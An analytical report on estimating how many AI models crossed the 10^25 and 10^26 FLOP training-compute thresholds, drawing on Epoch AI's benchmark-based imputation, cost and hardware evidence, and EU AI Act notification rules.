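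As a result, much of the best recent evidence is about models that have not crossed the threshold, while the companies most likely to train larger ones usually publish neither of the numbers needed to calculate training compute. Some closed models, such as Inflection-2, are exceptions. xAI and its owner Elon Musk have also said enough about hardware and training time for outsiders to estimate the compute of Grok-2 and Grok-3.

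Epoch AI's compute estimates for two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 differ in certainty. It estimates that gpt-oss-120b, released with downloadable weights on 5 August, was trained with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and it rates that estimate "Confident". Its estimate for GPT-5, the closed flagship released two days later, is 13 times as high but rated only "Speculative".

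## Models placed by benchmark scores, cost or resources

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training hardware, outsiders have to infer its training compute from weaker evidence. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed Claude 3 and Sora in a table of unconfirmed models. The public list now includes Claude 3 Opus based on its benchmark scores, and Sora based on a comparison of its videos with another model's.

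### How imputation works

Models trained with more compute generally get higher benchmark scores. Imputation uses this relationship in reverse, to estimate a model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI does this in four steps:

1. It collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models with known training compute and for the models it wants to place.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the scores of the known models as a function of their compute.
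3. It finds the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score and reads off the compute.
4. It takes the median of the results from all the available benchmarks.

The curve is S-shaped because scores rise slowly at first, then faster, and flatten out as they approach 100%. In its simplest form it is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives the formula for imputation:

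x = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Suppose that m is 24.5 and k is 1 for a hypothetical benchmark. A model that scores 65% then has an imputed compute of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while one that scores 62% has 9.8 × 10^24, just below the 10^25 threshold. Small score differences matter even more near the top of the curve, where going from 95% to 96% raises the imputed compute by about 70%, compared with 10% for going from 50% to 51%.

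Real benchmarks are similarly sensitive. On GPQA Diamond, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. A gap of three points therefore corresponds to about 80% more compute. In the study that introduced the S-shaped fit, Epoch AI's predictions of combined benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 points on average. An error that large on GPQA Diamond would change the imputed compute by a factor of about three. Using the median of several benchmarks helps unless the errors all go in the same direction.

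*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling gaps in its database, recommends combining compute estimates based on benchmark scores with whatever else is known about the developer's computing resources. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

### Why the method overestimates newer models

Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same amount of compute. If the models whose compute is known are older than the one being estimated, the curve reflects how much compute a score used to require, so the estimate is too high.

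The size of the error depends on how fast efficiency improves. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites a 2020 paper by his team that estimated the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68 times a year. He guessed in early 2025 that the rate had risen to about 4, though this figure seems to include cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI paper, also gives higher estimates than earlier research but finds them broadly consistent with it. If the unknown model is a year ahead of the known ones, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to reach 10^25 at a rate of 1.68, as would one trained with only 2.5 × 10^24 at a rate of 4.

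Epoch AI partly corrects for this by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But it expected the models it was estimating, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to be more efficient than Llama 3, so its estimates for them are probably still somewhat too high. It did not estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way, because that model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high.

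The S-shaped curves in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) could reduce the problem because they are fitted to the high end of the scores at each level of compute. Read in reverse, such a curve would give roughly the least compute that could explain a score, which is what an outsider needs to show that a model crossed a threshold. The curve would still need updating as training methods improve.

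Epoch AI also excludes reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. This uses extra compute for each answer, so a high score may reflect that compute and not a larger training run. Amodei explained that developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million could bring very large gains. A company could therefore also raise a model's scores substantially with little change in its total training compute.

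GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 and is the better model, but it probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. Imputing training compute from benchmark scores would probably have put the two models in the wrong order.

### Tests on models with known compute

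Epoch AI tested imputation by leaving out models whose compute it knew, fitting the curves to the rest, and then estimating their compute from those curves. For the last three rows of the table, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
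| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a model of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26, but often not enough to tell whether a model is above 10^25. Imputation put two of the seven models, Qwen2.5-72B and the middle Llama 3 model, above 10^25 FLOP when both used less.

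Five of the seven estimates are too high, as one would expect if efficiency gains bias the method upward. The largest error is for DeepSeek-V2, probably because it was unusually efficient for its time. Seven results are too few to measure the bias well. Only one model in the test had crossed the threshold, so the test provides little evidence about how often imputation would miss a model that had crossed it.

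Estimates imputed from benchmark scores can also be far too low. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP based on its scores, but the newer estimate in the wider database is about six times as high. If the newer estimate is right, the imputation error was larger for GPT-4.5 than for any model in the test. Both estimates put the model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Costs and ratios stated by developers

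A developer that keeps its hardware secret may still reveal roughly what a training run cost. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying those by the chip's speed and utilisation gives the compute.

Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Suppose that this means $30 million and that an H100 costs $2 an hour. Anthropic could then have paid for 15 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But other readings of the same remark are just as reasonable:

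| Cost | Price per chip-hour | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $3 | 30% | 7 × 10^24 |
| $30 million | $2 | 40% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| $50 million | $2 | 50% | 4.5 × 10^25 |

The costs and prices here are assumptions, while 30% to 50% is the utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. The remark alone can't prove that the model passed 10^25 FLOP, but it supports the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI imputed from the model's scores. Amodei also denied that a larger or more expensive model was involved in the training. If one had been, the imputed figure could be too high, because a model that learns from a larger one can score well with little compute of its own.

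For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI relied on a similar statement that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the low end is just above 10^25.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the known cost of training and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. If Mistral paid over 10% more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, the model falls below 10^25 FLOP. A discount would raise the estimate.

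According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024), the model reached over 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) commented that he had not known GPT-4's compute was public.

Epoch AI counts Inflection-2.5 as above 10²⁵ FLOP, on the assumption that it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2. That minimum is imprecise, since Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) gives only "~10²⁵ FLOPs". The assumption would be sound if the company made Inflection-2.5 by training Inflection-2 further, because the total would then include the earlier compute. Inflection AI called the new model "upgraded", which could mean either further training or a fresh run. On this evidence, the chance that Inflection-2.5 crossed 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly even.

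### Comparisons between video generators

Epoch AI counts Sora and Veo 2 as above 10^25 FLOP because it judges them better than Meta's Movie Gen, which it puts slightly below that threshold, and because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have greater computing resources.

Meta's paper, *Movie Gen* (2024), suggests that the reference model was considerably smaller. It describes a model with 30 billion parameters and gives the number of images and video clips that Meta used at each stage of pre-training. The longest clips come to about 73,000 tokens each. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. This rule leaves out much of the computation for attention, which is substantial for such long inputs, and adding it brings the total to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning used far fewer chips and probably adds little. If these figures are right, a video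 model would need about three times Movie Gen's compute to cross 10^25 FLOP, so outperforming Movie Gen is weak evidence that a model crossed it.

It is also unclear whether Sora did better than Movie Gen. Meta asked human raters to compare the two models' videos, and they slightly preferred Movie Gen on overall quality. Its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 5. Meta was testing its own product, and it had only the Sora videos that OpenAI had chosen to publish. To compensate, its staff picked the best of five Movie Gen videos for each prompt. Other tests may favour Sora, but this one does not support the case for counting it.

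The evidence for Veo 2 is better, though it again comes from a developer's tests of its own model. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2* describes a test on 1,003 prompts from Meta's benchmark, in which raters preferred Veo 2 overall. According to Fortune (2024), 59% of raters preferred Veo 2 to Sora Turbo and 27% preferred Sora Turbo, with similar results against Movie Gen.

The closest competitor in both companies' tests was Kling 1.5, from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Movie Gen was about level with it, and raters preferred Veo 2 to it slightly less than 50% of the time. Epoch AI counts Sora and Veo 2 but leaves Kling among the 22 uncertain models. Video quality hardly justifies that distinction, so the argument for it depends mostly on how much hardware each developer had.

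### A developer's resources

Epoch AI places Gemini 2.0 Pro above 10^25 FLOP because it performs at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google DeepMind had enough hardware for a run of that size. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own compute, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is imputed, so the performance comparison is between two models whose compute is uncertain. For GPT-4.1, Epoch AI similarly cites its better performance than GPT-4.5 and the additional hardware OpenAI had by then.

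A company's hardware indicates how much computing it could have used to train a model, but companies often use much less than that on any one model. According to Amodei, both DeepSeek and the American developers owned many more chips than they used to train their best-known models, and used the rest for research and other runs. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, a series that includes the H100. If they were as fast as the H100, 10,000 of them could have performed 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with only about a third of that number of operations.

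Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's smaller models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 FLOP, although OpenAI could have afforded much larger runs. A developer's resources are therefore more useful for ruling out that a model passed the threshold than for showing that it did. Large resources are stronger evidence when the model is the developer's flagship, as Gemini 2.0 Pro was, because a company has more reason to spend heavily on it.

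### How errors affect the total

In a count, every listed model adds one, whether its estimate is barely above the threshold or far above it. An alternative is to give each model a probability of having crossed the threshold and add the probabilities. The example below is an illustration, not a published estimate.

It assumes that imputation errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale. A mean error of a factor of 2.2 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43 in base-10 logarithms. If C is the imputed compute, the probability that the true value exceeds 10^25 FLOP is:

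P = Φ((log10 C − 25) / 0.43)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a distance from the threshold into a probability. The table gives the formula's results for the seven models on Epoch AI's list whose figures come mainly from imputation.

| Model | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% |
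| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 91% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 97% |
| Expected count | | 5.8 |

The list counts seven models here as above the threshold, while the expected count is about 1.2 lower. But models listed below the threshold may also have crossed it. A model imputed at 5 × 10^24 FLOP has a 24% chance of having done so, so five such models would add 1.2 to the expected count and cancel the difference. Epoch AI's 22 uncertain models would add 1.1 if their chances averaged 5%. Doubts about individual models therefore do not necessarily mean that the total is too high.

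The result depends little on the exact size of the errors. Epoch AI gives estimates of this quality a 90% interval of a factor of 10 in either direction, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.61. With that value, the expected count for the seven models falls from 5.8 to 5.4.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally likely. Smaller models are more common than larger ones, so an imputed value of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP is more likely to be too high than too low. The chance that such a model crossed 10^25 FLOP is therefore probably below 68%. Correcting for this would also lower the chances for models imputed below the threshold.

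The seven estimates may also share errors, because they all depend on similar benchmarks and reference models. If efficiency gains inflated one estimate, they probably inflated the others. If every estimate were twice the true value, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would drop below 10^25 FLOP, leaving five models. If every estimate were four times the true value, which is about the error that one year of efficiency gains at Amodei's rate would produce, only GPT-4.5 would remain. An error that large in all seven is unlikely, given the separate evidence on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost and the upward revision for GPT-4.5. Still, the total is much less certain than it would be if the errors were independent.

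Epoch AI tested imputation on only six models, all released in 2024 with downloadable weights, and none of them was a reasoning model. Most leading models released since mid-2025 are closed and reason before answering, so the mean error for them is probably higher than 2.2.

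## Evidence on runs near or above 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI has at various times estimated that four models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but none of its tables has all four above that threshold. The list of 33 has two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The August 2026 table has three: Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out after all four, but its estimate is lower.

| Model | Release | List of 33 (FLOP) | August 2026 table (FLOP) |
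|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26, high-precision | 3.5 × 10^26, Likely |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, low-precision | 3.8 × 10^26, Likely |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | No estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not on the list | 5.0 × 10^26, Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not on the list | 6.6 × 10^25, Speculative |

### Grok-3 and Grok 4

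Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI based the estimate on public statements about the training run because, as the article *Grok 3 Scales Up* noted, xAI had not disclosed the total compute.

If xAI trained Grok-3 on 100,000 H100s, the size most observers assume for its cluster at the time, and ran them at 40% utilisation, it would have performed roughly 3.4 × 10^24 operations a day. At that rate, Epoch AI's older estimate corresponds to about 135 days of training and its newer one to about 102. Both are plausible for a flagship model, whereas a total below 10^26 FLOP would mean that xAI finished in less than a month. Grok-3 therefore very probably crossed the 10^26 threshold. The "Likely" label is more cautious because, if the newer estimate were 10 times too high, the true figure would be 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

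Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. It based this on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague, which makes both the chip-hours and the FLOP very uncertain.

The chip-hours suggest a total somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. At full 16-bit speed, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate implies 57% utilisation, unless xAI did part of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

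Reinforcement learning could lower the estimate for Grok 4 further, because chips spend much of that stage generating answers, which they do less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on a slightly weaker chip, but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours went into pre-training at 40% utilisation and the other half into reinforcement learning at 10%, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate but more than twice the 10^26 threshold.

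It is less clear whether Grok 4 is a second base model or a further-trained version of Grok-3. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute on Grok 4 as on Grok-3. Many observers took xAI's launch presentation to mean that the two models had equal amounts of pre-training and probably the same base.

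Epoch AI's newer estimates are compatible with that reading. Let P be the pre-training compute of both models and R the compute for reinforcement learning on Grok-3:

P + R = 3.5 × 10^26

P + 10R = 5.0 × 10^26

Solving these gives about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP for P and 1.7 × 10^25 for R. Reinforcement learning would then account for 5% of Grok-3's compute and a third of Grok 4's. This split is uncertain because both totals are, but it shows that Grok 4 could have reached 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP without a new pre-training run.

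Grok 4 seems more likely to use a shared base model than a new one. If so, xAI has one base model above 10^26 FLOP, and a strict count of new training runs should not include Grok 4 separately. EU practice would lead to the same result.

### Claude Opus 4

The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is the weakest of the four. Anthropic has given a rough cost for some of its Sonnet models, but Epoch AI cites no such figure for Opus 4 and infers its compute from other Claude models. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up successor. Because Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4, Epoch AI concludes that it probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, perhaps on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

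The listed value of 1.5 × 10^26 is near the top of that range. The midpoint is exactly 10^26 on a logarithmic scale, which suits errors of this kind, so the range implies roughly even odds that training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The starting point, the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also slightly lower in Epoch AI's August 2026 table, at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP compared with 3.6 × 10^25 on the list.

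Anthropic could probably have afforded a run of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, such a run takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2024 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, and OpenAI was spending billions. But being able to afford such a run is only weak evidence that Anthropic spent that much on Opus 4.

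### GPT-4.5

The older list puts GPT-4.5 below 10^26 FLOP because of its benchmark scores, but OpenAI's account suggests a larger run. The technical notes in *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4 and had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. The article *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* also puts the increase in pre-training compute at a factor of ten.

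Ten times GPT-4's estimated compute is 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI may have fallen short of that target, but just under five times GPT-4's compute would have been enough to cross 10^26 FLOP.

Hardware evidence supports this. In a study of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). The table combines these ranges with assumed utilisation rates, and its third row uses the midpoint of each range.

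| H100s | Days | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 90 | 30% | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 40,000 | 90 | 40% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 70,000 | 128 | 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 165 | 40% | 5.6 × 10^26 |

Only the first row is below 10^26 FLOP, and it combines a small cluster, a short run and low utilisation. The estimated cluster size might be too low, because it covers only one Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI studied partly through satellite images. Tootoonchian's remark suggests that chips elsewhere contributed too. The price of GPT-4.5 also suggests that it is a very large model, since OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for it as for GPT-4o.

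This evidence makes the newer estimate of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP much more credible than the one on the list. It also means that GPT-4.5, rather than Grok-3, may have been the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok-3, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run lasted from about May to September 2024. With the midpoint inputs, the run would have passed 10^26 FLOP after six weeks, in the summer of 2024.

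### Why GPT-5 is probably below 10^26 FLOP

OpenAI had previously used about 100 times as much compute for each new generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed this pattern. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute.

According to Epoch AI's explanation, published in September 2025, developers of most language models had until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning for reasoning much more productive. Tripling the compute for later training then helped at least as much as tripling it for pre-training, and required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

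Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques allowed a developer to cut pre-training by a factor of roughly ten without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training that uses the new techniques. The estimate is based on limited data, and the factor varies between benchmarks.

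According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the same methods to GPT-4.5, or give a smaller model enough later training to match GPT-4.5's total training compute, because either would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality tasks, which take time to prepare. OpenAI also had reason to hurry, since Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

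The argument that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is stronger than the argument that it used less than 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 could have used half as much and still exceeded 10^26. The estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 doesn't rule this out, because its margin of error is a factor of 30, but it is consistent with the explanation. If pre-training used a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI could have added a lot of reinforcement learning before the total reached 10^26.

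Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data might raise the figure for GPT-5. Epoch AI points out that a larger model could have generated training data for a smaller one, and EU rules would count that compute if the data are private. But GPT-5 would need another 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 10^26. A model with a trillion active parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, would have to generate 17 trillion tokens to use that much, which is more text than Meta used to pre-train Llama 3.1-405B.

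A newer and better model does not always come from a larger training run. GPT-5 is the clearest example, but Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Assuming that every new flagship exceeded 10^26 FLOP would therefore overstate the total.

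Epoch AI expected this pause to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and further growth would then make the whole run much larger. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although shortages of data or suitable tasks could prevent this.

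### How many developers have enough chips

Another approach is to ask who could have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

About 100,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29. A developer that can train for 90 days needs only about 32,500 chips to reach 10^26.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, in H100-equivalents, five American developers were using at the end of 2025, including rented chips. The last column below is the share of its compute that each developer would need for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

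| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.3% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 5.3% |

Even at the low end of the intervals, none of the five would need more than 6%. The conversion between chips is imperfect because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by speed at 8-bit precision, while the calculation here uses 16-bit. The margin is large enough that this difference does not change the conclusion.

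Total compute can be misleading if the chips are spread over many sites, because a single run needs fast connections between them. By late 2025, this was not much of an obstacle. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Those runs would total 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as the estimate for Grok 4. By September 2026, the largest known site was the one Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in just over four days.

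At least five developers could train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The true number may be higher, because Epoch AI started with the American companies it knew best, has not yet covered the leading Chinese ones, and knows little about frontier AI work at Microsoft and Amazon. If DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips were all as fast as H100s and available for a single run, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

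Some other well-known developers almost certainly could not have afforded a run of 10^26 FLOP in that period. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu report that, over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. At $140 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken nearly all of MiniMax's spending and about two-thirds of Z.ai's.

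At least five developers could therefore have crossed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, but public estimates suggest that only OpenAI and xAI probably did, and that Anthropic possibly did. Google DeepMind and Meta had more compute than xAI, but neither has a model with a published estimate above the threshold. Meta's highest is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, for Llama 4 Behemoth. Google's newer models have no estimates, so the lack of a known crossing may just reflect how little the company discloses.

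### How developers divide their compute

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, enough for about 35 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each. Only one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, is known to have come from a run that large.

Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the R&D total. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 12% of R&D spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

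Developers also need chips to serve users. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and running its products, while R&D had a larger share in 2024. If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they would get 5% of the total. With the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, that would allow about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Depending on how the company divided this compute, it could do one run above 10^27 FLOP, eleven of 10^26, or over a hundred of 10^25.

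Some runs may never become public. Denain and Wu count models that companies train but never release as a normal cost of R&D. They think it likely that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each either released their largest models of 2025 or built their unreleased commercial models on the same bases, which would mean these companies have few hidden runs above the compute thresholds. But this judgement covers only products for customers, so a failed or purely internal run could still be missing from every public list.

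The public record of the largest runs has barely changed since mid-2025. Grok 4 was the largest known model in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run a year later, the month OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. But Epoch AI has no compute estimates for most of the leading closed models released since Grok 4, including xAI's Grok 4.3.

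If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. A lack of money probably didn't prevent this. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 70 times the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at the price assumed here. Developers may have continued to use their compute for experiments, serving users and training smaller models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or they may have made larger runs whose compute outsiders have not been able to estimate.

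## Counts from legal notifications and company filings

Developers know how much compute they used, and EU law requires them to notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. These notifications could replace much of the guesswork in outside counts, but they are confidential, and no official list or total has been found.

### How EU notification works

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate a model's cumulative training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, the provider must keep monitoring the model's compute, even after release, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the compute passes the threshold or the provider expects it to.

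The notification should state the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it. With the permitted error of 30%, the actual compute behind a reported 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, which is still a far more precise figure than most outside estimates.

A count of notifications could still overstate the number of crossings, because providers have to notify in advance and some may later cancel or cut short the run they reported.

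The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies to notify it by 16 August if they had trained, or were planning to train, a model above the threshold that they wanted to release after 2 August. It could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some companies may therefore have notified after the deadline during the first year, though there is no public evidence either way.

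### Rebuttal and designation

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can also argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results, or forecast results if training is not finished. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It does not accept safety measures as an argument, because in its view they reduce a risk that the model still presents.

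The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been close to the frontier in 2023, but a provider releasing one today would have a better chance of rebutting the presumption. The extra obligations apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the obligations end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

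The Commission can designate smaller models on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the AI Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The number of models with systemic risk is therefore:

models above 10^25 FLOP − successful rebuttals + designations below 10^25 FLOP

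If 30 models on the EU market were above the threshold, providers had rebutted the presumption for four of them, and the Commission had designated two models below it, the legal total would be 28. Readers would need the numbers of rebuttals and designations to work out from that total how many models were above the threshold.

### No official list so far

The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to its *Article 52* page. This duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information. The provision sets no deadline and does not require the list to include compute figures.

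Two European Commission pages explained how to submit notifications, but neither listed who had done so or gave a total. In April 2026, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directed providers to EU SEND, a platform for sending documents confidentially. In May, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gave a contact address for notifications and mentioned that the 10^25 threshold was under review.

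The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a "first list" of more than 180 organisations that signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, which is not a count of models above either compute threshold.

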